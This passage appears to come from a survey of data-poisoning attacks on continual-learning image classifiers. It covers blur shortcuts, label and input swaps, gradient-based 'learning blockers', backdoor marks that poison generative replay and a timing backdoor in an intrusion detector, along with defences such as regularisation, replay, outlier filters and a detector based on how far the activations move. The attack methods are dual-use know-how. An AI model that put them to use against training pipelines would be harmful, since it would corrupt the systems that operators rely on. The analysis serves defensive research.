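The attack barely harmed later learning under EWC. On CIFAR-10, EWC did too badly for its results to mean much. On CIFAR-100, it reached 57.2% accuracy on the later tasks with clean data, which left plenty of room for a drop, but no version of the attack lowered that by even one percentage point. The published averages come from five runs and have no margins of error, so small changes in either direction may be chance.

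The evidence that one poisoned task harms later ones therefore comes from LwF and a close relative of it, and doesn't extend to regularisation-based learning in general. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that LwF runs every new image through the old network. If that network has learned to associate sharpness with certain classes, it will assign too much probability to those classes on each later task, and the penalty trains the new network to do the same. EWC only keeps the weights near their old values and doesn't use the old network's outputs.

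### Did the model fail to learn, or did it mix up the classes?

Accuracy on later classes can fall even if the model learned them well. These experiments are class-incremental, so the model must choose among all the classes it has seen, and after BAIT it assigns far too many images to the poisoned task's sharp classes. Some of these images may come from a later task whose classes the model could tell apart if it had to choose only among them. Testing the same models with task labels would show how much of the loss comes from this misassignment and how much from poor learning, but Pawlak and colleagues report only results without task labels.

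They did check whether the poison had badly damaged the network's internal features by plotting its outputs for clean test images. The classes didn't collapse into one cluster, but there was a subtle shift that led to errors on clean images, and the boundaries between classes in later tasks were slightly distorted. These results would fit either cause.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) provides separate evidence that a model can keep a shortcut after training on the task where it learned it. The paper does not study attacks, but its set-up resembles BAIT. Lee, Jung and Moon split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and turned most of the images in half of the classes to greyscale, so that colour became a cue to the class. At the strongest setting, 99% of the images followed this pattern. To measure how much the model relied on colour,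 they took test images that it classified correctly, switched each one between colour and greyscale, and counted how many it then got wrong.

When only the first task had the colour cue, models still relied more on colour in the tenth task, after nine tasks without it. This happened with both LwF and EWC, especially when they favoured stability over plasticity. With LwF, reliance on colour also grew with the number of earlier tasks that had the cue. A supplier who delivers several poisoned tasks might therefore do more lasting harm than one who delivers a single poisoned task, though nobody has tested this with blur.

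The model kept the shortcut, but its accuracy on the tenth task was roughly the same whether or not the first task had the cue. In this test, the model was given the task each image belonged to, so it couldn't confuse classes from different tasks. This makes it more plausible that such mix-ups caused part of the loss in the blur experiments. The result doesn't settle the question, because a colour cue may behave differently from a blur and Lee and colleagues left most of the detail in the images intact.

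### Almost every image has to change

The attacker has to blur a large share of a class's images to do much harm. On CIFAR-100, altering 80% of the images in half of task 4's classes did much less harm than altering all of them. When Pawlak and colleagues varied both the share of images altered and the strength of the blur, the share mattered more. Even a moderate blur lowered accuracy when at least 90% of a class was altered, but the strongest blur had a negligible effect when the share was too small. The mildest blur did almost nothing except slightly lower accuracy on the poisoned task itself.

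The shortcut may again explain this. If a fifth of a class's images are sharp, a network that relies on blur gets those wrong, so training pushes it to learn what the objects look like. Sadasivan and colleagues found the same in ordinary training. With class-specific blur on 80% of CIFAR-10, the network reached 85.6% accuracy on clean test images, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%.

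This limits who can carry out the attack. A supplier who provides every image of a class can do it, but one who provides only half probably can't. The attacker also has to alter many files, so to stay hidden they must choose a distortion that passes for poor photography.

### The first task is the most damaging to poison

Pawlak and colleagues also used BAIT on each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks in turn. Poisoning the first task did by far the most harm, and the model then struggled to learn the later tasks. This agrees with the constructed model, which learns the shortcut if its weights start from zero but not if it has already learned the right feature.

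Earlier work had found that blur does the most harm at the start of training, even without a change of task. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto blurred all the CIFAR-10 training images for the first part of training, then continued with 160 passes through the sharp ones. If the blur lasted longer than about the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. Blurring the images for 40 passes later in training made little or no difference. Temporarily flipping the images upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with pure noise did less harm than blur. The researchers think this is because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about natural images from noise. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration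 in Deep Networks* (2022) again found that the longer the early blur lasted, the lower the final accuracy.

Those experiments resemble BASE because every image was blurred, and the classes stayed the same throughout. They can explain only part of BAIT's effect on a first task of two classes followed by eight new ones.

A model that has already learned other tasks may also be less likely to rely on a shortcut. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, trained networks on eight groups of CIFAR-100 classes and then on four new groups. In two of the new groups, every image had a small magenta square in one corner. A network trained on both tasks with a replay method called DER++ scored 60.1% on those two groups with the square visible and 67.6% with a black patch over it, so the square lowered its accuracy. A network trained only on the second task scored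 62.8% with the square and 60.8% with the patch, a difference well within the spread between runs. Neither network depended much on the square. Gu and Shi put the square in the last task, so the results don't show whether a shortcut carries over to later tasks.

The first task is also the hardest for a real attacker to reach. Pawlak and colleagues point out that the trainer has much more control over it than over later batches. A trainer could check it more carefully, or start from a network that someone else has trained on clean images.

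### Learning blockers

BAIT harms whichever task comes next. Kluss and Bunzel instead consider an attacker who knows which task is coming and wants to stop the model from learning it. They call the altered data "learning blockers". Their example is a system that learns to detect new types of cancer as doctors describe them. An attacker who tampers with one batch of data could keep the system from learning the next type. The operator would find nothing wrong at the time, because the data for that type haven't arrived yet.

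Pawlak and colleagues reported in 2025 that later tasks can be damaged. Kluss and Bunzel do not cite this work and state that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before. Their attack is new in targeting a particular future task.

This attacker needs more than a supplier normally has. The simplest attacks require only control of one task's data and knowledge of a label from another task, which a malicious employee or a database intruder could have. The more elaborate attacks also require a copy of the current model and knowledge of how the victim trains it, although Kluss and Bunzel suggest that an outsider might reconstruct an approximate copy by querying the model.

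In all the experiments, each task consists of a single class. On MNIST, for example, the model learns the digit 0, then 1, and so on up to 9.

### Swapping labels or pictures

The first two attacks make the poisoned task contradict the victim task, the future task that the attacker wants to block. In label exchange, the attacker labels all the 2s as "9", so the model has already learned a wrong meaning for "9" when the real 9s arrive. In input exchange, the attacker keeps the label "2" but replaces every picture of a 2 with a picture of a 9. When the model is later trained on more 9s, now labeled "9", it has to learn a second label for the same kind of image.

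Neither attack is clean-label. Input exchange doesn't change the label field, but anyone who opened the files would find 9s in a folder of 2s. Input exchange also requires images of the future class.

On MNIST, Kluss and Bunzel tested iCaRL, a learner that stores a few images of each old class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples it resembles most. Without an attack, its accuracy on the victim task was between 61% and 100%. Label exchange lowered that accuracy for every pair of tasks they tried, by up to 62 points. Input exchange worked best when the poisoned task came first and the victim task came much later. Replacing the 0s with 9s lowered accuracy on the 9s by 60 points, while attacks on neighbouring tasks lowered accuracy less.

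This again suggests that early poison is the most harmful, but the digits always came in the same order. The attack on the first task always targeted the 0s, and the most distant digit affected was always the 9. Kluss and Bunzel acknowledge that they couldn't test other orders, so some of the pattern may come from the shapes of the digits.

The CIFAR-10 experiments included two more learners, ER-ACE and DER. ER-ACE replays stored images and calculates the loss on them separately from the loss on new ones. DER, which is unrelated to DER++, adds a new set of feature-extracting layers for each task and freezes the old ones. Label exchange lowered accuracy on the victim task for all three learners, by up to 40 points for DER. Input exchange had a weaker and less consistent effect. It partly lowered the victim task's accuracy for iCaRL and ER-ACE, but left it nearly unchanged for DER and raised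 it in one case. It also increased forgetting in all three learners, by up to about 25 points.

### Pulling images towards another label

The other four attacks change pixels and keep the correct labels. The attacker trains a copy of the victim's model and uses it to see how each image scores against another task's label. Write $x$ for the original image, $\tilde x$ for the altered one, $y_{\text{other}}$ for the other task's label and $\theta'$ for the copy's weights. In the attraction attacks, the attacker looks for

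$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\lVert \tilde x-x\rVert_2\le 6} L(\tilde x,\,y_{\text{other}};\,\theta').$$

This makes the image look to the model like a member of the other class, so the two classes become hard to separate. The repulsion attacks replace the minimum with a maximum. Pushing the image away from the other class should force the model to change its weights more to learn the image, and the model's protection against forgetting should resist those changes.

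Each attack comes in two versions. In the "coincident" version, the attacker alters the images of the victim task itself, using the label of the previous task. In the "preceding" version, the attacker alters the images of the previous task, using the label of the victim task, and leaves the victim task's own data clean. Only the preceding version tests whether poison in one task can stop the model from learning another.

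The published formulas for both kinds of attack use the same downhill step towards the other label. They differ only in whether the attacker keeps the image with the smallest or the largest loss. If the experiments followed the formulas, the repulsion attacks may not have pushed the images very far away.

The bound of 6 limits the total size of the change, not the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by about 0.11, or 28 of 255 brightness steps. That is close to the smaller of BrainWash's two noise bounds. Kluss and Bunzel describe the changes as hard for a person to see.

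### Altering the victim task works, altering the one before mostly doesn't

Kluss and Bunzel report 4,480 runs across the six attacks, although the counts they list for each experiment add up to 4,500. Half are comparison runs without an attack. On CIFAR-10, they test each attack on eight pairs of neighbouring tasks and three learners, with ten attacked and ten clean runs for each combination.

When the attacker altered the victim task's own images, accuracy on clean test images of that class fell to nearly zero for all three learners, with one exception for repulsion at the third of the ten tasks. Without an attack, DER had scored above 80%.

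These are the largest effects in the paper, but they are weak evidence about continual learning. Altering the training images of a class can make a model fail on that class in ordinary training too, as joint training on blurred images showed. The harm also did not have to spread from one task to another. On average, the attacks altered fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a task. Blur had little effect when a fifth of a class stayed clean, so it is unclear why a class with more than half of its images intact should become almost unrecognisable.

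The preceding attacks gave much weaker results:

| Learner | Attraction, task before altered | Repulsion, task before altered |
|---|---|---|
| DER | Same as without an attack | Lower in four of eight cases, much higher in one |
| ER-ACE | Slightly lower in five of eight cases, over 20 points higher in one | Mostly the same, much higher in one |
| iCaRL | Higher in five of eight cases, lower in three | Two clear rises and one clear fall |

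The entries describe accuracy on the victim task, and they don't show the consistent losses we would expect if these attacks reliably blocked learning. The largest losses that Kluss and Bunzel attribute to repulsion were about 10 points, and attraction helped iCaRL more often than it hurt. Average forgetting under repulsion was below zero for all three learners, meaning that accuracy on earlier tasks rose slightly, which is the opposite of what an attacker would want. Accuracy on the poisoned task's own clean test images fell by up to 70 points, but a trainer who tested that task on clean images would notice.

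Attraction had no effect on DER, possibly because DER learns each task with fresh layers. Features distorted by the poisoned task therefore don't prevent the new layers from learning the clean task.

So only the exchange attacks show a large, repeated loss on a future task whose own data are clean, and they depend on contradictory labels or images. No one has shown that slight changes to correctly labelled images in one task can reliably stop a model from learning a later task that the attacker chooses.

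### All three learners keep old images

iCaRL and ER-ACE store examples from earlier tasks. DER does too, despite its separate layers: *DER* (2021) describes a second stage that retrains the classifier on the current data together with a memory of old ones. None of the three is exemplar-free, so the experiments don't measure what learning blockers would do to a model that keeps no old data.

The effect could be weaker or stronger in methods that store no past data. After an input exchange, iCaRL's store holds 9s labelled "2", which conflict with the real 9s that arrive later. A model without a store would have no such images. But under LwF, the old network would score each new 9 as resembling a 2, and the penalty would push the new network to preserve that output while it learns the correct one. EWC would keep no record of individual outputs and would only penalize changes to the weights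 that produced them. The same swapped images could be tried on LwF and EWC without any new method.

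## Do stronger constraints or stored examples protect the model?

All these attacks depend on training that moves the weights too far or in the wrong direction. A trainer might therefore try to resist poison by changing how the model learns, without identifying the bad data first. One option is to raise the regularisation strength λ, so that no task can change the model much. The other is to replay real or generated examples of old tasks.

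### Raising the regularisation strength

Abbasi and colleagues tested different values of λ with EWC on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. Each victim used one value for all ten tasks, and the attacker poisoned the tenth without knowing that value. BrainWash increased forgetting and lowered average accuracy on the nine old tasks across the values tested, including 500,000, the best setting for this benchmark. Higher values weakened the attack only slightly and greatly reduced the victim's accuracy. The researchers conclude that a high λ is not an efficient defence.

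The large loss of accuracy probably comes from keeping λ fixed throughout. The victim also learned tasks 2 to 9 under the strong penalty, so it learned them less well. The small drop in forgetting is also less reassuring, because a model that never learned a task well has little accuracy to lose. Abbasi and colleagues did not test raising λ only for a batch from a doubtful supplier.

Pawlak and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10 for LwF and blurred half of the classes in the fourth of six CIFAR-100 tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost compared with a clean run at the same λ:

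| λ | Tasks before the poisoned one | Tasks after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1 | −12.6 |
| 10 | −7.1 | −7.4 |

Raising the penalty from λ = 1 to λ = 10 reduced the damage to later tasks but more than doubled the damage to earlier ones. It did not reduce the damage overall, as the five unpoisoned tasks lost an average of 6.9 points at λ = 1 and 7.2 points at λ = 10.

### Why a stronger penalty can increase the damage

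The two results seem to conflict, since a higher λ slightly reduced forgetting in one experiment and worsened the damage to old tasks in the other. But the experiments used different attacks, learners and measures. Abbasi and colleagues report the forgetting and accuracy of the attacked model, while Pawlak and colleagues report the gap between attacked and clean models. The values of λ also aren't on a common scale, because EWC multiplies λ by the importance of each weight and LwF multiplies it by a mismatch between outputs.

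Both results could also hold for a single learner if the damage first rises and then falls as λ grows. A model with one weight and made-up numbers shows how. After the old task the weight is 0 and accuracy on that task is 100%. Accuracy then halves with every unit that the weight moves. The best weight for the new task is 4 if its data are clean and 6 if they are poisoned. With clean data, the victim minimises

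$$\tfrac12(w-4)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

so the weight ends at 4/(1+λ). With poisoned data it ends at 6/(1+λ).

| λ | Old accuracy, clean new task | Old accuracy, poisoned new task | Damage from poison | Progress towards the clean new task's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 4.7 points | 100% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 50% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 35.4% | 14.6 points | 25% |
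| 9 | 75.8% | 66.0% | 9.8 points | 10% |
| 49 | 94.6% | 92.0% | 2.6 points | 2% |

Without a penalty, training on clean data already destroys most of the old accuracy, so poisoning can do little further damage. A moderate penalty preserves more accuracy, which leaves more for the poison to damage. A very strong penalty prevents nearly all the damage but also nearly all the learning. In Pawlak and colleagues' test, LwF may have been in the range where a stronger penalty increases the damage from poisoning, while EWC, at or above its best λ, was in the range where a stronger penalty reduces it. Nobody has checked this by running one attack on one learner over a wide range of penalty strengths.

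In this model, every increase in λ raises accuracy on old tasks after the attack, even though the measured damage from the poison grows at first. A trainer who cares only about old tasks would therefore be right to raise λ.

LwF may have a further weakness because it calculates its penalty on the new images. When half of the classes are blurred, much of the penalty preserves the network's outputs for blurred pictures, and raising λ strengthens that part too. EWC calculates its importance estimates from each old task's data before the poisoned task arrives, so the attacker can't distort them this way.

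The smaller damage to later tasks is simpler to explain, because a network that changes less during the poisoned task also learns less of the blur shortcut. The smaller damage also counts against the idea, raised in the last section, that LwF's penalty passes the shortcut on to later tasks. If that were the main cause of the damage, a stronger penalty should have made it worse.

If the penalty strength λ is infinite, the weights never change. Pawlak and colleagues point out that poison then has no effect, but the model can't learn anything either. Hu and Duan apply this limit to single tasks, treating a rejected task as one trained with an infinite penalty. The trainer then gives up only the suspicious task, but has to know which one to reject. Hu and Duan also design a penalty specifically to resist poison, which is covered in a later section.

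### Stored examples confine the damage

Pawlak and colleagues repeated the blur attacks on learners that keep 2,000 real images. On CIFAR-100, that is 20 images per class by the end if the learner divides the space equally. In the main version, the learner has no penalty and mixes the stored images into its training on each new task. The next table compares this learner with LwF, which stores no images. BASE blurs the whole task, and BAIT blurs half of its classes. The figures are changes in final accuracy, in percentage points, and a few are derived from the other columns.

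| Images and attack | Learner | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BASE | With store | +0.8 | −74.8 | +0.5 | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BASE | LwF | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, BAIT | With store | −0.1 | −39.7 | +0.5 | −7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, BAIT | LwF | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-100, BASE | With store | +0.6 | −42.9 | +0.4 | −6.8 |
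| CIFAR-100, BASE | LwF | −13.3 | −16.2 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| CIFAR-100, BAIT | With store | +0.3 | −22.4 | −0.1 | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, BAIT | LwF | −7.1 | −17.4 | −7.4 | −8.9 |

When the learner stored past examples, no attack lowered its accuracy on the earlier or later tasks by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, its accuracy on the poisoned task was much lower than LwF's. When the attacker blurred all of that task's training images, the learner with stored examples classified none of the task's clean test images correctly on either dataset, while LwF classified 39.9% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100.

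The stored images probably caused this. They are sharp and belong to other classes, so blur becomes a reliable sign of the new classes, as in joint training. A sharp test image from the poisoned task then looks like an old class. This would also explain why accuracy on the earlier CIFAR-10 classes rose from 84.5% to 93% right after the BASE attack, since the model had almost stopped mistaking sharp images for new classes.

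Stored examples therefore confine the damage to the poisoned task, but they don't always reduce the total damage. Under BASE on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell by 14.5 points with stored examples and by only 2.7 with LwF. The learner with stored examples still ended with higher accuracy, 64.6% compared with 57.8%, because it had started much higher.

A second learner, GDumb, discards its network after each task and trains a new one on the stored images alone. The attacks didn't lower its accuracy on unpoisoned tasks either. This is weak evidence on CIFAR-100, where GDumb reached only 20.4% accuracy without an attack, but stronger evidence on CIFAR-10, where it reached 66.9%.

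This protection may not extend to stronger attackers. The blur attacker never sees the model, but the BrainWash attack uses the victim's weights. In the conference version of the BrainWash paper, Abbasi and colleagues report that this attack also harms learners that replay old examples.

### When many tasks are poisoned

Hu and Duan compared EWC with a version of iCaRL, which stores a few images per class. They shuffled the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images and split each collection into 100 tasks of 500 images. Each task is thus a random mix of all the classes, so forgetting is much less of a problem than when every task brings new classes. The store held ten images per class for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100, which for CIFAR-100 makes 500 images, as many as in a task.

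For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. For CIFAR-100, they used a large pretrained network to turn each picture into 768 numbers, called features, and trained only a final layer on them. The attacker altered these features instead of the pixels. A supplier who delivers pictures couldn't do this directly, because the trainer calculates the features.

In the first test, the attacker poisoned ten of the 100 tasks. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to every feature of every training image in those tasks. iCaRL reached higher accuracy than EWC on both datasets. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL's clean stored examples, which limit how far the model drifts in the attacker's direction.

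The order reversed on CIFAR-100 when the attacker could poison every task, and iCaRL did significantly worse than EWC. This noise averaged zero and was much smaller. Under the paper's definition of the noise budget, it would typically change each feature by about 0.07 if spread evenly. But the attacker calculated it separately for each learner and aimed it at the directions in which the model was most sensitive. Hu and Duan attribute the result to iCaRL's lack of a penalty, which leaves the attacker free to move the weights.

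Another possible explanation is that when the attacker poisons every task, the learner has no clean examples to replay, because every image it could store carries noise. Testing a learner with both a store and a penalty would help separate the two explanations, but Hu and Duan left the penalty out to isolate the effect of replay. The two tests also differ in the size and type of noise, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of poisoned tasks alone.

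### The store may not be clean

When an attacker poisons only one task, all the examples stored before it are clean. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. After even one poisoned task, the learner stores some of the poisoned images and replays them during every later task, as happened with Kluss and Bunzel's label swaps.

An attacker might also alter the stored examples. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a detector of network attacks that learns eight classes of traffic in four stages. Replay reached 99.95% accuracy, compared with 3.2% for EWC and 7.0% for LwF. When the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label, replay's accuracy fell to 0.53%, even with the smallest store. Training without any store or penalty gave almost the same accuracy,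 0.52%.

Any operator would notice that collapse, but not the second attack, which was a backdoor. The attacker changed the timing values in some stored examples of harmless traffic, so the detector learned to treat the altered timing pattern as harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but Ariffin and colleagues estimate that at least 95% of the attack traffic carrying the pattern passed as harmless. Their estimates are rough, since three of the nine exceed 100%.

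An attacker can also target the choice of which examples to replay. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) lowered accuracy and increased forgetting by controlling only that choice, without changing any image, label or weight.

A trainer who has to delete old data can't keep stored examples, however well protected. Fresh examples of old classes could partly replace them if they keep arriving. In another of Ariffin and colleagues' tests, which involved no poisoning, harmless traffic was the only class that appeared at every stage, and EWC's final accuracy rose to 77.0%. But its average score across the eight classes, weighted equally, was only 0.35 out of 1, so most of the gain came from recognising harmless traffic.

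### Generated examples can bring back the wrong labels

The PACOL experiments showed that clean-label noise can harm generative replay, even though this method doesn't need stored real images. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack that exploits the generator's imperfections. The attacker changes labels as well as pixels. The model learns the poisoned task well at first but forgets it once the next task begins.

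In the main experiments, the attacker adds a faint mark to 25% of a task's images and gives them wrong labels. A separate network produces a different mark for each image, and each mark may change 5% of the pixels. The classifier learns to give the wrong label only to images with the mark, so it still classifies ordinary test images correctly.

The trainer then trains a generator on the same data. The generator learns the wrong labels but reproduces the marks badly, so during the next task it supplies images such as an unmarked 0 labelled "1". The classifier learns from these that ordinary 0s are 1s, and the trainer no longer has any real 0s to correct it.

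The marks have to be hard to imitate. Kang and colleagues found that generators easily copied a fixed white square, and even shapes with random colours and positions. They therefore made each mark depend on the image that carries it. For two images $x$ and $\hat x$, with marks $B(x)$ and $B(\hat x)$, the attacker's training includes the term

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert}{\lVert B(x)-B(\hat x)\rVert}.$$

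The attacker minimises this term, which is large when different images get similar marks. Another 15% of the images carry a mark made for a different image but keep their correct labels. This teaches the classifier to respond to a mark only when it is on the image it was made for.

To check whether generators lose the marks, Kang and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them. When 90% of the training images carried the new marks, only about 40% of the generated images did. When the mark was a fixed white square instead, the two percentages were almost equal.

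In the main test, on split MNIST, accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, but accuracy on past tasks, which had stayed high with clean generative replay, fell to about 25%. Past-task accuracy fell to about 30% with 15% of the images mislabelled and stayed above 70% with 5% mislabelled. On split CIFAR-10, it fell to 0%, the same as with no replay.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights and practises on substitute models instead. In one test, the substitute classifier had a different design from the victim's. Mislabelling only 5% of the images cut accuracy on past tasks from 90% to 35%, a much larger drop than in the matching test where both classifiers had the same design. It is unclear why a less similar substitute should produce a stronger attack.

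The attack still requires a lot of access, since the attacker poisons every task as it arrives and has to control the labels. Anyone who compared the images with their labels would find the errors. Flipping a quarter of the labels without adding marks is even easier to notice, because accuracy on the current task then drops below 20% from the second task on.

Kang and colleagues' reasoning also implies that a perfect generator would defeat the attack. It would copy the marks along with the wrong labels, so the classifier would keep its backdoor but still recognise ordinary images. Storing the real poisoned images should have the same effect. Kang and colleagues tested two common types of generator, and a better one might preserve more of the marks.

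The trainer could also filter the generated images. Kang and colleagues tried a standard outlier detector, which discards the samples that least resemble the rest. It easily removed clean images with flipped labels but was much less effective on the poisoned generator's output, where traces of the marks had turned into random noise. Accuracy on past tasks stayed below 50%, even when the filter discarded a quarter of the images, the same share the attacker had mislabelled.

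## Can poisoned images or poisoned tasks be detected?

The defences in the last section mostly leave the poison in the training data and try to limit the harm. Finding and removing the poison might work better. A trainer could look for signs of it in the new model's accuracy, in individual images, or in how much training on a whole task changes the network.

### Accuracy on the new task looks normal

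The easiest check is to measure accuracy on validation images, which the trainer holds back from training. These normally come from the same delivery as the training images, so if the supplier has blurred every picture of a bicycle, the validation pictures of bicycles are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues measured the effect with LwF on CIFAR-100. When the fourth task was clean, validation accuracy was almost the same as accuracy on separate clean test images. When they poisoned the task, validation accuracy still looked reasonable, but test accuracy was far lower.

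Right after training on a clean fourth task, the model classified 78.9% of that task's clean test images correctly. This accuracy was 64.4% when the attacker blurred the whole task (BASE), 52.2% when the attacker blurred half of its classes (BAIT), and 37.1% when the attacker spread five distortions over all its classes (MULTIBASE). The trainer sees none of these figures. A slightly low validation score wouldn't prove that the task was poisoned, because some groups of classes are harder than others and nobody knows in advance what accuracy a new task should reach.

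Test images from someone other than the supplier would expose this kind of poison. A hundred images, ten for each new class, would measure accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect BAIT's loss of 27 points, and probably BASE's loss of 14.5.

However, these photographs would show only the new classes, so they would not reveal the loss on old tasks that Han and colleagues' attack causes, or the damage that Kluss and Bunzel tried to do to future tasks.

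### Filtering out unusual images

The next step is to inspect the images themselves. Liu and Ditzler tried four standard filters on two kinds of poison: old images with flipped labels, and the correctly labelled PACOL images that imitate their effect. Each filter ranks the images by how unusual they look, and the trainer removes the most unusual ones:

- The distance filter averages all the images of a class to find its centre, then removes those farthest from it.
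- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and treats whatever falls outside as foreign.
- An isolation forest splits the data again and again at random. An unusual image usually ends up alone after only a few splits.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded an image's surroundings are with how crowded its nearest neighbours' surroundings are. An image in a much emptier spot is suspect.

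In every test, 1% of the new task's images were poisoned, and the filter could remove between 1% and 5% of that task's images. Removing 5% at random would catch 5% of the poison, so a filter that removes 5% needs to catch more than that to be better than chance.

The first test used only the digits 0 and 1 from rotated MNIST. With a budget of 5%, the distance filter caught 98.5% of the flipped samples but only 7.8% of PACOL's. The flipped samples were most likely easier to catch because they came from a task with a different rotation, so they differed from the new digits in angle as well as having the wrong label. A PACOL image is a real image from the new task with a little noise added, so it stays close to its own class.

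The one-class support vector machine did best against PACOL on the digits, detecting about 18% of the poisoned images. The isolation forest and the local outlier factor detected between 6% and 8%.

Liu and Ditzler then used two tasks from split CIFAR-10. They ran the filters on the raw pixels and also on features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of a network trained on the first task. A continual learner has such a network anyway. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples caught when the filter removed 5% of the task:

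| Filter | Flipped labels, pixels | Flipped labels, features | PACOL, pixels | PACOL, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centre | 10.3 | 57.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| One-class support vector machine | 52.5 | 52.9 | 16.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest | 11.6 | 59.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor | 16.3 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Even flipped labels are much harder to find among photographs than among digits. Against PACOL, three of the filters did slightly worse than random removal, so by their measures the altered images were slightly more typical than the clean ones.

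The exception is the one-class support vector machine on features, which caught 57.7% of the PACOL samples, and 33.7% when it could remove only 1% of the task. Liu and Ditzler call this surprising and don't explain it. The other three filters worked on the same features and found almost nothing, so the result probably isn't due to the features alone, even if noise designed to disturb a network shows up more in them than in the pixels.

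In a task of 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, this filter would discard about 58 poisoned images and 442 clean ones, and leave 42 poisoned images in place. We don't know whether that is enough, because Liu and Ditzler report how many samples the filters caught but not how well a model trained on the remaining data performs. Split CIFAR-10 is also the benchmark on which PACOL did very little damage even without a filter. The obvious next experiment is to run the same filter on the house numbers of split SVHN, where PACOL lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

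### When the poisoned images are the majority

All four filters look for a few odd images among many normal ones. In the blur attacks, the odd images are the normal ones.

The distance filter can fail when much of a class is poisoned. Suppose one feature measures blur and equals 0 for every sharp image and 3 for every blurred, poisoned one. If one image in 100 is blurred, the class centre lies at 0.03. The blurred image is 2.97 away from it and the sharp ones are 0.03 away, so the filter easily finds the poison. If half of the images are blurred, the centre moves to 1.5 and every image is equally far from it, so the filter cannot tell them apart. If 90% are blurred, the centre lies at 2.7 and the filter removes the sharp images first.

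Under BAIT, the images in a class are either all blurred or all sharp, so blurred images don't stand out within their class. A trainer could see the difference by comparing classes, but a filter that can remove only 5% of the task's images would leave nine-tenths of the blurred ones even if it made no mistakes. BrainWash raises the same difficulty because it adds noise to every image in a task.

A trainer who expected blur could measure the sharpness of the images in each class. But such checks catch only the distortions the trainer anticipates, and the public collection that Pawlak and colleagues used has many others.

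### Measuring how far a task moves the network

If nearly every image in a task may be poisoned, judging the whole task makes more sense than judging each image. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each task, training on the task, and then testing whether it changed the network by a suspiciously large amount. If it did, the trainer restores the saved weights and moves on to the next task.

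The test uses activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces for an image. The trainer runs the task's images through the old network and the new one and averages the activations of each layer over all the images. Write $v_l$ for the distance between the old and new averages at layer $l$. The trainer adds these distances up, layer by layer, and plots the running total against the number of layers included. A straight line from the first point to the last makes an angle β with the horizontal. If the layers are one unit apart and there are $L$ of them,

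$$\tan\beta=\frac{v_2+v_3+\dots+v_L}{L-1}.$$

For instance, if the running total rises by 1.2 over four steps, the angle is about 17 degrees, and if it rises by 2.4, the angle is about 31 degrees. Since the number of layers never changes, comparing angles is equivalent to comparing the total movement in all layers after the first.

To set the threshold, the trainer picks an early task, assumes it is clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds and records the angles. The simplest rule uses the largest of these angles as the threshold and flags any later task whose angle exceeds it. With this rule, the test detected 80% of BASE attacks and 60% of BAIT attacks. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that BAIT alters only half of the classes, which makes the change in the data harder to detect.

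### How good is the detector?

Pawlak and colleagues also report total accuracy, the share of all tasks that the test judged correctly, as 92.3% for BASE and 86.2% for BAIT. They state that 92% of the tasks in this evaluation were clean. If so, these results would be poor, because a detector that always answered "clean" would score 92%. One can also work out the false-alarm rate $f$ that this mix implies. For BASE,

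$$0.923=0.92\,(1-f)+0.08\times0.80,$$

which gives an $f$ of about 7%. The same sum for BAIT gives about 12%. Only 51% of the alarms for BASE would be right, and 31% of those for BAIT.

But the stated mix can't be correct, because the detailed results contradict it. For BAIT, they list 97.8% accuracy on clean tasks at this threshold, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The published accuracies all fit an evaluation with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which makes 69% clean. Always answering "clean" would then score 69%, and the detector clearly beats it. The next table converts the percentages into counts on that assumption, for four of the thresholds they tried:

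| Threshold, from the angles on the early task | Clean tasks flagged | BASE attacks caught | BAIT attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 1 of 45 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 90th percentile | 1 of 45 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Largest angle minus the interquartile range | 4 of 45 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 75th percentile | 9 of 45 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

At the largest-angle threshold, 16 of 17 alarms were correct for BASE and 12 of 13 for BAIT. Real suppliers presumably poison tasks less often than in this evaluation, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice. If 8% of tasks were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, about 76% of alarms would be correct for BASE and 70% for BAIT. If 1% were poisoned, about a quarter of alarms would be correct.

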